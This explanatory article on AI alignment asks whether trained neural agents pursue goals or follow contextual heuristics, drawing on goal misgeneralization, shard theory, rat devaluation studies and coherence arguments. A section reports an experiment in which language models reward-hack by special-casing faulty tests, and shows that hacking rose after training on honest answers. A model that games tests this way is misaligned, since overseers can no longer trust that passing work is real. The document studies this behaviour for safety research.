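# Goals or heuristics in trained neural agents: whether the opposition is a false dichotomy

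## What counts as a goal and what counts as a heuristic

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what happens. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, and its behaviour after training depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. Developers use this method to train networks that play video games, networks that steer simulated robots, and language models that act as agents. A network can behave well throughout training and then badly in a new situation. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that fails this way was pursuing a wrong goal or following heuristics, or rules of thumb, that no longer fit. The answer matters for AI safety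 because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong thing can do more harm than one that merely stops working.

Part of the disagreement concerns facts about networks. Another part concerns the words "goal" and "heuristic", which people use in several senses at once.

### How reward shapes a policy

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into probabilities over its actions. In deep reinforcement learning this function is a network with weights θ, and π_θ(a | o) stands for the probability of action a given observation o. The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, lets the agent play through an episode τ, adds up the reward R(τ), and then changes the weights:

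$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here α is a small step size and t indexes the time steps of the episode. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes action a_t more probable after observation o_t. A large positive reward moves the weights far in that direction, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. Commonly used algorithms refine this basic rule.

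The designer's choice of what to reward enters the formula only through the number R. The alignment researcher Alex Turner emphasises this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions, and that this alone does not give the agent a goal of getting reward. In his example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash reinforces subroutines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away.

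Many different policies can earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's weights that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for one version of the problem, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour out of distribution (in situations unlike the training ones).

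### Three policies in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle cell of a corridor 21 cells long and one cell wide. It observes the whole layout and can step in any of four directions. Reaching a coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Throughout training, the coin is at the right-hand end, ten cells from the start. The set-up is a simplified variant of CoinRun, a video game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used for the same purpose.

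Policy A always steps right. Policy B steps towards the coin if it is within three cells and otherwise steps right. Policy C searches the layout for the shortest route to the coin, wherever it is, and takes the first step of that route.

In training, all three agents walk ten cells to the right and earn a reward of 1. Random exploration doesn't distinguish them either, because an agent that strays to the left still has the coin on its right. They behave differently only when the corridor is changed.

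| Where the coin is | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, clear path (training) | Collects it | Collects it | Collects it |
| Two cells left of the start | Walks to the right end | Turns left and collects it | Turns left and collects it |
| Left end, ten cells away | Walks to the right end | Walks to the right end | Walks left and collects it |
| Right end, behind a wall with a side passage around it | Pushes against the wall | Pushes against the wall | Takes the side passage and collects it |

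Suppose a tester leaves the path clear and places the coin at random in one of the 20 cells other than the start. Policy A collects the coin from 10 of the 20 cells, because it walks over every cell to its right. Policy B collects it from 13, and policy C from all 20.

### Three questions under two words

One way to decide whether policy C had the coin as its goal is to look only at its pattern of behaviour. "It goes to the coin" predicts what policy C does in every row of the table, and would also do so in layouts that nobody has tried. The same description fails for policy A when the coin is on the left. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a forum essay, applies this kind of test to a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it. If the rat is then placed six steps away, it makes sense to say that it walks to the lever if it takes six steps and presses, but not if it takes three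 and paws the air. The essay distinguishes a steady endpoint ("internal coherence") from skill at getting round obstacles ("behavioral flexibility"), and points out that a system can have either without the other. In the corridor, moving the coin tests for a steady endpoint, and the wall tests for flexibility.

Different computations can produce the same behaviour. A policy could match policy C in every row of the table without any search, by storing the correct step from every cell for each of the four layouts. This policy would have the coin as its goal in the behavioural sense, because it adjusts its actions to reach the coin when circumstances change. It would also consist of heuristics in the mechanical sense, because each stored entry links a situation to an action without comparing outcomes. Two people who describe the policy differently may therefore not disagree about anything.

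An observer can still learn something about mechanism from behaviour. If a wall can be present or absent at each of twenty places, there are 2²⁰ possible layouts, just over a million, even with the coin in a fixed position. A stored list soon fails to cover that many layouts, so success across many unfamiliar ones is evidence of something like search, though not proof of it.

The literature uses both senses. For Shah and colleagues, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and they explicitly don't require an inner representation of the goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, set a stronger standard, "planning towards internally-represented goals", which requires a policy to consistently choose its actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Policy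 C meets that standard, but its stored copy does not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that behavioural measures are sometimes impossible to compute and that it is difficult to determine mechanistically where goal-directedness begins.

Policies A, B and C receive the same reward at every step, so their reward histories can't show which behavior training reinforced. If training produced policy A, it strengthened a link from any observation to a step right, whereas if it produced policy C, it strengthened a search whose answer happened to be "right" every time. We therefore can't conclude that the agent learned to pursue coins because it was rewarded for them, or that it learned only to go right because that is all it did.

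### Goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization

Researchers distinguish two kinds of failure outside training. In capability misgeneralization, the agent loses its skills and acts ineffectively. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent that must visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it has a partner that already knows the order, so it learns to follow the partner. When the experimenters flip the agent's observations upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they swap the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows the new partner through an obstacle course and repeatedly incurs penalties.

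Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that, in the test setting, the model could do what the intended goal demands with a little further tuning, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent gets low reward but still acts capably and appears to optimise a different reward. They support this with a statistical comparison between goal-directed and undirected explanations of the agent's path.

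A clear example in the corridor would be a variant of policy C that searches for a route to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. It takes the side passage when there is a wall, and it walks away from every coin on its left. Policy A behaves like this variant as long as the path is clear, but it stops at the wall instead of going round. Someone who had run only the middle two tests would have credited policy A with a goal, and would have had to withdraw that conclusion after the last test.

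Policy B is harder to classify. When the coin moves, it still walks without trouble, and it collects a coin two cells to its left, which it never had to do in training. That is evidence against capability misgeneralization. But goal misgeneralization requires a wrong goal, and it is hard to find one that fits. "Reach the coin" does not explain why the policy abandons a coin four cells to its left, and "reach the right end" does not explain why it turns back for a coin at three. "Reach the coin if it is within three cells, otherwise the right end" covers both cases, but only by repeating the rule, and if that counts as a goal, every policy has one. Even this tailored goal does not fit what the policy does at the wall. Policy B also matches none of the three ways Langosco and colleagues list in which a policy that has learned one maze, with a fixed start and a fixed goal, might carry over to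 others: going to where the goal used to be, acting at random once it leaves a memorised path, or solving the maze wherever the goal is.

It is also unclear whether policy B, which collects 65 per cent of randomly placed coins on a clear path, does badly enough for either label. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, so their definition does not settle the case.

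Trained networks produce such in-between cases too. In a small grid game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it for colliding with monsters. The agent could pick up shields to protect itself. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps, in which it often destroys all the monsters and no longer needs shields. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum and still count the case as goal misgeneralization. That is a reasonable way to use the label, but when a goal lies on a spectrum, the label is not much help in predicting what the agent will do next.

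### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists faced a similar problem in explaining animal behaviour. A hungry rat presses a lever and gets food. According to Edward Thorndike, the food strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, but is not part of what the rat learns. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns that pressing leads to food. The two theories predict the same behaviour as long as the rat is hungry and pressing the lever delivers food.

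We can tell a goal from a heuristic by making the food a rat works for worthless and seeing whether the rat still presses the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other, and let both groups press the lever without receiving any food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The second group rules out the possibility that any food aversion would reduce pressing equally. Withholding the food matters because a rat that received the disgusting pellet after each press could learn to stop during the test, and we could no longer tell what it had learned before.

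The result favours Tolman, but longer training can reverse it. In the standard pattern, which Drummond and Niv (2024) describe in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, rats press less when the food loses its value if their training was moderate (say, four daily sessions), but keep pressing if it was extensive (say, fifteen). Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. This order does not always hold. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports rats that were insensitive to devaluation after two and after eight sessions, sensitive after sixteen, and insensitive again after thirty-one.

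In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, tied this pattern to two families of learning algorithm. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out the value of an action by searching forward through the consequences. A model-free learner stores one number per situation and action, Q(s, a), the reward it can expect in the long run, and corrects that number after each experience:

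$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) the stored value of the situation that follows. Suppose that pressing leads to food and that food is worth 1. Both learners value the press at 1. Now an illness away from the lever turns the worth of the food to 0. The model-based learner searches forward from the press, arrives at food, finds 0, and stops pressing. The model-free learner looks up Q for the press and still finds 1, because it has kept no record of where that 1 came from. Only fresh experience at the lever can lower it. Evidence from people supports the link: in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants who learned a task in a model-based way were later more sensitive to devaluation.

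A single animal can act both habitually and toward a goal within seconds. Drummond and Niv recount an experiment in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Sated rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system is more certain of its estimate, and that forward search is more reliable close to the reward, where it has fewer steps to simulate. On this evidence, we can ask whether a particular action is goal-directed at a particular stage of training, but it makes little sense to ask this of the rat as a whole.

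Two cautions apply when the devaluation test moves from rats to networks. First, "model-based" and "model-free" describe training algorithms as well as ways of choosing, and the training algorithm does not determine how the trained network chooses. Ngo and colleagues point out that a network trained by a model-free method could still learn to represent outcomes and plans in its weights and activations, though they consider it an open question how far existing networks do so. Second, devaluation tests whether behavior changes when an outcome loses its value, which the corridor tests leave out. Policy C finds a new route whenever the coin moves, but its target is fixed, so it would go on fetching coins even if they became worthless. It therefore passes every test in the table but would fail the one that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats.

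### The three positions

One camp holds that trained policies are bundles of heuristics, each triggered by its own context, much as policy B is. A second camp, which includes Ngo and colleagues, expects that as policies become more capable, training will increasingly push them to coherently pursue goals they represent internally. A third holds that the two descriptions are compatible, and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree that can vary between situations.

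## The view that trained policies are bundles of contextual heuristics

The main modern statement of this view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. They presented it as an account of how people acquire values, and its supporters also apply it to neural networks. A shard is a set of computations that influences decisions in certain contexts and exists because similar computations led to reward in similar contexts before. Shards range from near-reflexes to computations that can plan.

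The theory makes three assumptions about the human brain. Most of its local wiring starts out random, it learns by predicting what it will experience next, and it also learns by reinforcement from simple reward circuits that the genome specifies. These assumptions also carry over to some AI systems, such as a language model that starts from random weights, learns to predict text and then goes through reinforcement learning.

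### From reflex to shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. Suppose the genome specifies a circuit that produces reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch in similar situations. At this stage she has only rules like "if a pouch is in the centre of my visual field, move my arm towards it". Juice behind her doesn't affect what she does, because she can't yet represent juice she doesn't see.

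Meanwhile, she is learning to predict her surroundings, and eventually she can represent a pouch behind her. One day she happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the reflex she already had. This time the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to her belief that there is juice behind her.

Planning develops through the same process. To predict her surroundings, the baby has to learn the effects of her own movements. She can then acquire rules such as "if this movement will probably bring a pouch into view, make it", which reward also strengthens. The early reflex was a heuristic in the strict sense, but the later rule depends on a predicted outcome, and a shard made up of many such rules starts to look like a goal.

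By now the baby has other shards, such as one for getting the attention of friendly adults. If she turns to the juice, then to an adult, then back to the juice, she gets neither, so learning tends to remove this switching back and forth. Pope and Turner describe the result as "bidding". Each active shard raises the probability of plans that, according to the baby's world model, lead to the thing it formed around, and may lower the probability of others. Pope and Turner don't picture shards as little agents with their own world models. They estimate that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

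Pope and Turner argue that the juice shard forms around juice, even though sugar reward did all the strengthening, because reinforcement acts on the computations that took part in the decision. The baby's representation of juice took part, but a thought like "this will set off my reward circuit" did not, so there was no such thought to strengthen. An adult with a juice shard who considers having the circuit stimulated by a wire in the brain will predict drinking less juice afterwards, and the shard will bias the adult against the plan. Pope and Turner accept that people can also form shards around pleasant experience itself, but deny that reinforcement has to produce such shards.

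### What the theory claims about trained agents

Lawrence Chan, who wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Ngo and Mindermann, condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022 and had reservations about all of them. The basic thesis is that shards are a better model of an agent than a single utility function (a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes). Shards also differ from the "subagents" of some other theories, which are themselves rational agents. A juice shard, for example, might stay inactive for weeks and respond only to one kind of bottle. Shards mostly steer towards things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and only rarely towards raw sensations.

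Another thesis is that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes. Chan's illustration is a model-free learner that starts with pessimistic estimates and never explores. Suppose such a learner chooses between a left lever that gives a reward of 5 and a right lever that gives a reward of 1. It starts with an estimate of −10 for each, always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, and happens to pull the right lever first. With a step size of 0.5, its estimate for the right lever becomes −10 + 0.5 × (1 + 10) = −4.5. Its estimate for the left lever is still −10, so it never tries that lever. If it had pulled the left lever first, it would have kept pulling left for ever.

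Nobody disputes that training can be path dependent, but shard theorists expect strong path dependence from almost all current reinforcement learning methods, whereas Chan expects developers to avoid many of the resulting problems by first training on large bodies of data or on human demonstrations. Some shard theorists also claim that the network's architecture matters little, and Chan has evidence against this. In experiments on networks that learned a form of clock arithmetic, a small transformer solved the task using three to five wave frequencies, while a simpler network of comparable size used up to fifty. Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights also settled on different frequencies, even though every update used the same full dataset. This casts some doubt on a further thesis, that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values through the rewards they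 give and the order in which they give them. However, the experiments used a toy task that doesn't involve values, and Chan treats the question as empirical.

The thesis most relevant to the dispute over goals is that agentic shards, which plan towards a specific goal in every context, will eventually control the agent. A person trying to eat less sugar may avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. An agent with one stable ranking of outcomes would have no reason to do this, since it could walk down the aisle and decide whether to buy. On Pope and Turner's account the detour makes sense, because seeing sweets activates the sweets shard most strongly, and a shard capable of planning can steer the person away from the aisle. Avoiding the aisle also keeps the sweets shard from being reinforced, since a shard has to activate to be reinforced.

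Chan gives a toy model of how this would play out. Each shard has a score z, and the agent follows shard i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If two shards each have a score of 0, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement raises the planning shard's score to 3 and leaves the other at 0, the agent follows the other shard in about 5 per cent of decisions. If the planning shard's score reaches 6, that falls to about 0.25 per cent. No one knows whether real networks work like this. Chan agrees that an agent made of shards would become more agentic as it became more coherent, but he suspects that the shards might merge instead of one taking over.

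Shard theorists expect an agent that starts as a loose collection of heuristics to move closer to coherent goal pursuit as it becomes more capable, though Richard Ngo complains that they neglect the question of how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

### Why Turner distrusts arguments from selection

Many people who worry about advanced AI reason that training favours whatever earns more reward, so enough training will produce an agent that pursues reward. Turner disputes this inference with the claim that "reward is not the optimization target". Chan defends a careful version of the inference. On Chan's account, an agent trained on a narrow task can do perfectly well by pursuing a proxy, something that correlates with reward in training. As developers train on more kinds of task, fewer proxies correlate with reward in all of them, and agents that pursue an imperfect proxy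 should lose out to agents that pursue reward directly.

Turner replies that training can only act on what the agent has done. He imagines a glitch in StarCraft that gives an enormous reward to a program that performs 300 precise actions in a row. A policy that maximised training reward would exploit the glitch. But even if the program had a one-in-two chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, and until it did, no update would push it towards the glitch. Agents also fall short of maximum reward in more ordinary ways. Well-known game-playing agents died in their games during training, and researchers still counted them as advances.

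Turner also points out that, as in the corridor, the same record of rewards fits many policies. Training an AI system on human approval "selects for" seeking approval, but it equally selects for seeking approval until next year and then doing something else. People mention the first description because it comes to mind easily.

His third complaint is that selection arguments leave out the mechanism by which training changes the network. He compares them to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows the basics of natural selection but no biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would have a huge advantage over other wolves. They would, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. Similarly, to predict what training will produce, we need to know which changes to the network are possible, and that depends mostly on the details of the mechanism.

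These are good reasons not to treat reward-seeking as inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Another participant in the debate noted that agents trained on a game's score usually still score fairly well from new starting positions, so whatever they learned must track the score beyond the exact situations they trained on. Chan, borrowing a comparison from Rohin Shah, likens treating reward as the agent's target to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in important cases but a decent approximation in most. Turner's own estimates are more moderate than his slogan. He gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60 per cent chance that reward is at least one of the things they care about for its own sake, though he said he felt confused about the matter.

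### Interlocking heuristics and subnetworks

A common objection is that shard theory restates the assumption of many machine-learning researchers, especially sceptics of deep learning, that a network is just a set of heuristics. Turner says he has always taken that assumption to mean an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions", whereas he means heuristics that chain together, interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

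On the shallow view, the baby in the juice example has a long list of rules for grabbing and turning, and a capable agent has a longer list. In Pope and Turner's story, the turning rule works only because the baby already has a grabbing rule to use after turning, and the planning rule draws on a world model that developed separately. An agent built this way could handle situations that no list of rules covers.

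The theory still leaves open what a shard is in a network. One reader compared it with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program in which part of the network estimates how good a position is. That part presumably responds to context, as neural networks generally do, so it is unclear what saying that it consists of shards adds.

Beren Millidge suggests a more concrete interpretation of shards as loosely coupled, fairly independent subnetworks, each of which implements a behaviour that was rewarded in the past. Each shard is active to the extent that the current situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and the shards compete for control of the output through something like the formula in Chan's toy model.

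The claim that policies are bundles of contextual heuristics could be false, because networks can be organised in other ways. A policy might devote most of its computation to interpreting its input, comparing the current state with past ones until it settles on a single action, which it then takes. Any competition would be between interpretations of the scene rather than between behaviours. Or the network might be a single circuit that every reward slightly adjusts throughout, and that nobody could usefully divide into parts.

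Millidge's evidence was mixed, and none of it came from agents. In Inception V1, an image classifier, researchers had found curve detectors feeding into fur detectors, which fed into dog detectors. These were so intertwined that the network seemed more like one big circuit. In language models, researchers had isolated more self-contained circuits, such as one that works out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Millidge knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients, the kind shard theory is about.

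### A test with perfect labels

If reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action, training should strengthen bad reasoning whenever it leads to a good answer. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) looked for this effect in a language model in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*.

The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with several tests, one of them wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the faulty one, which the experimenters counted as a hack. They first told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked in 28 per cent of its answers. They selected honest solutions from ten attempts at each problem, using another language model as a judge and then checking by hand, which caught two or three hacks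 the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and an honest final program.

Then they deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on what remained. On new problems from the same set, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. A second copy, trained on the same examples with the instruction left in, hacked less often than before.

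The reasoning is the likely cause. All the final programs were honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20 per cent. In one trace it considers a workaround for the incorrect test, then decides to write the correct logic first.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts, and not reinforcement learning. The two are close relatives here. Keeping the honest answers and discarding the rest resembles a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for hacking, except that the experimenters changed the prompt between generating the text and training on it. If x is the problem, r the reasoning and y the final program, training raises

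$$\log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The first term on the right raises the rate of hacking by making reasoning about tests more common. The second lowers it by making an honest program more likely once the model has reasoned that way.

Training can make a model hack more often overall even if it makes the model less likely to hack when it thinks about passing the tests. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10 per cent of its answers and hacks in half of those, so it hacks 5 per cent of the time. If training raises the first figure to 40 per cent and lowers the second to 30 per cent, the model hacks 12 per cent of the time. If a model already thinks about the tests in 80 per cent of its answers, that figure has little room to rise. If it stays at 80 per cent, the same drop in the second figure reduces the model's rate of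 hacking from 40 per cent to 24 per cent.

The results on other models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained several other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction deleted. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. Every model hacked more when trained with the instruction deleted than with it left in. These results count against subliminal learning as an explanation for the whole effect. In subliminal learning, a model's outputs pass on its traits through patterns with no visible connection to those traits, and this kind of transfer mostly fails between different base models.

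Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad generalisation, called the result a win for his view of reward. One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* distinguished two claims. The weaker claim is that a model trained on text containing a certain line of reasoning will produce that reasoning more often. The stronger claim, which Turner made in 2022, is that reward strengthens whatever hidden computation produced the output. The first can be true without the second, because training pushes the network towards whichever internal route most easily yields the same text, which may not be the route it originally took. The reasoning in this experiment was part of the text the model learned to reproduce, so the result supports the weaker claim and gives much less support to the stronger one.

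Training on the final programs alone, with the reasoning removed, would help separate them. Several commenters asked for this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. If hacking still rose, the cause would have to be something other than the written reasoning.

There is also some doubt about how surprising the result is. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* stresses that the training and test problems came from the same distribution, unlike in studies of goal misgeneralization. One commenter objected that there was still a shift, since the experimenters filtered out every hack in training and none at test. Another pointed out that developers already use a similar procedure deliberately, to make a model behave as if it had a helpful prompt when it doesn't. The experimenters confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it,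 and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer who labels every outcome correctly can end up with a model that cheats more than it did before.

### Is it new, and could it be wrong?

Some critics accept most of shard theory but say its ideas predate Pope and Turner. Neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, as choosing between actions such as fleeing and mating according to the strength of "bids" from different brain regions. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked since the 1990s with "options", small policies that a higher-level controller switches on and off. Millidge jokes that people are reinventing behaviourism, but for agents it correctly describes. The harshest version of the criticism is that the theory's true claims are old, its new claims are confused, and its vocabulary makes the existing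 research hard to find.

When a reader brought up economists' work on preferences that people construct on the spot, Turner replied that shard theory addresses a different question. The economists describe how preferences vary with context, while he and Pope offer a hypothesis about where the variation comes from. Shard theory could be correct even if it is unoriginal, and its resemblance to the lamprey counts slightly in its favour.

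Critics from behaviour genetics argue that the theory fails for people because human values and personality are substantially heritable. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, yet the genome presumably doesn't encode mathematics and may instead affect how well or in what way certain brain regions learn. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to networks that start from random weights.

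A more serious objection is that shard theory is vague. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards. Another critic complained that nothing he had read ruled out shards being small utility maximisers that switch on in certain contexts, which is close to what the theory was supposed to replace.

Shard theory can explain either result of a devaluation experiment. If a rat stops pressing the lever after its food has made it ill, a shard theorist can say that the illness created a shard that weighs against any plan leading to the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the theorist can say that the sight of the lever triggers an old reflex. Both explanations are reasonable, but the theory doesn't predict which result will occur.

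Pope and Turner anticipated the objection that their theory could explain anything. They consider the made-up claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and reject it because nothing in people's past would have reinforced timidity around sunflowers. A reader replied that people might learn to be timid in nature and be reminded of it by sunflowers. When asked for falsifiable predictions, a defender of the theory said it was best tested by checking its assumptions, such as the assumption that the brain does reinforcement learning. He added that a person's shards are so sensitive to past rewards that the theory shouldn't be expected to rule out many values. This defense is reasonable for people, whose reward histories nobody has recorded, but weaker for neural networks, because experimenters can log every reward, rerun the training with a different history and examine the weights.

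Turner agrees that the theory needs more precision, but argues that an informal theory can still yield predictions that others can check. He predicted, for example, that a maze-solving network trained to find cheese would tend to head for the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training, and look for cheese once it got there. He studied that network to find out what the circuits behind an agent's motivations look like.

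## The view that coherent goals emerge from training

The second camp goes further than shard theory, expecting training to produce agents that pursue the same few goals across very different situations. Its supporters base their arguments on program length, the losses caused by inconsistent choices, the knowledge a competent agent needs, and the way values change as a mind develops. These arguments support different conclusions. An agent can plan without one fixed target, and it can have perfectly consistent preferences without caring about the future.

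### Search as a shorter program

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the best-known version of the compression argument. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that searches through options for those that do well on an objective the network represents internally. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and when tasks vary a lot, a policy that searches for ways to meet one objective can be much simpler than a policy with a separate rule for every situation.

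In the corridor, which has 21 cells and twenty possible walls, a table of the correct step for every cell in every layout has 21 × 2²⁰ entries. Each entry takes 2 bits because there are four directions, so the table takes about 44 million bits, or 5.5 megabytes. A programmer can write a shortest-path search in about a kilobyte, and specifying the coin's cell takes another 5 bits. If the coin moves, a new table takes another 5.5 megabytes, while the search needs only a new 5-bit target.

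Comparing search with a full table makes search look better than it should, because a full table is about the longest way to write down a set of heuristics. Keeping one hand on the left-hand wall is a short rule that leads out of many mazes without comparing outcomes. It can fail in mazes with loops and often takes a longer route than necessary, so search would do better only if training included mazes where the rule fails or rewarded speed. Program length may also be the wrong measure, because gradient descent finds networks that it can reach by small changes to the weights, and a network can do only a limited amount of computation before each action.

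Even where compression favours search, the search need not have a single target. Suppose training rewards an agent for fetching coins in red rooms, keys in blue rooms and levers in green rooms. A short policy for this task has one search procedure shared by all the rooms and a small function that maps the room's colour to a target. The function takes a few bits per colour. The resulting agent plans, but its target depends on the context, much as shard theorists would predict.

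Some defenders of the single-goal view think this is only a difference in wording. A person who likes winning tries for checkmate in chess and tries to score in football, and we can still say she wants one thing. Critics answer that something that generates goals isn't itself a goal, just as a search procedure isn't a plan.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour in a yellow room, which the agent has never seen. An agent with one broad goal behind the three targets would work out what that goal requires there. An agent with only the colour function would pursue whatever target the function returns for yellow. Compression favours whichever takes less space. With three colours that is probably the function, but with thousands of kinds of task it might be the broad goal.

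### Money pumps and expected utility

Coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay one cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a cup of tea and a dollar. A trader offers it cocoa for the tea and a cent, then coffee for the cocoa and a cent, then tea for the coffee and a cent. The agent accepts each time and ends up with its tea and 97 cents. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has the tea and one cent.

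No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of tea would have to be higher than that of coffee, which would have to be higher than that of cocoa, which would have to be higher than that of tea. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it chooses between gambles as if it were maximising expected utility,

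$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

where p_i is the probability of outcome x_i and u(x_i) is its utility. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

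Many people in AI safety inferred from such results that an advanced agent, which presumably wouldn't let anyone pump it for money, would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, objects that maximising expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. Take any policy π that responds to each history h of observations and actions with a definite next action, and define

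$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn per step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind. So does policy A while it pushes against the wall, and so does the agent with the drinks, if each swap round the cycle earns it 1. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument, every behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviours are not goal-directed, so we can't infer that an agent has goals from the fact that it maximises a utility function.

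The formula needs a small fix if episodes can end. Suppose the policy's third action ends the episode, so following the policy earns a reward of 3. An agent that took a different third action and then followed the policy until step 100 would earn 99. Giving no reward after the first departure from the policy fixes this, so Shah's point still holds.

The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories, which include the agent's own actions. If utility depended only on the final state, such as which drink the agent has and how much money, going round the cycle would be a loss. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about values over the state at some final time, in a world where the current state and action fully determine the next state. Behaviour can then be inconsistent with any ranking of final states, as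 when an agent can reach either of two final states from two different starting points and strictly prefers a different one each time. But this assumes that the agent cares about final states, and Shah asks why we should expect an AI system to do so.

One answer, based on the compression argument, is that storing arbitrary preferences over histories would take a table larger than the physical universe, so any agent that people can build must have preferences with more structure than that. This is true, but the structure need not involve outcomes, since a very short program can make a robot twitch.

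A better answer appeals to training. If an agent's reward depends on how much money it has at the end of an episode, paying to trade in circles lowers its reward, and training will weaken the habit. The full argument is then that training makes the agent care about outcomes, and that a capable agent that cares about outcomes will choose consistently among them. The money pump supports only the second claim. Shah thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he bases this on facts about people and training and denies that the theorems support it.

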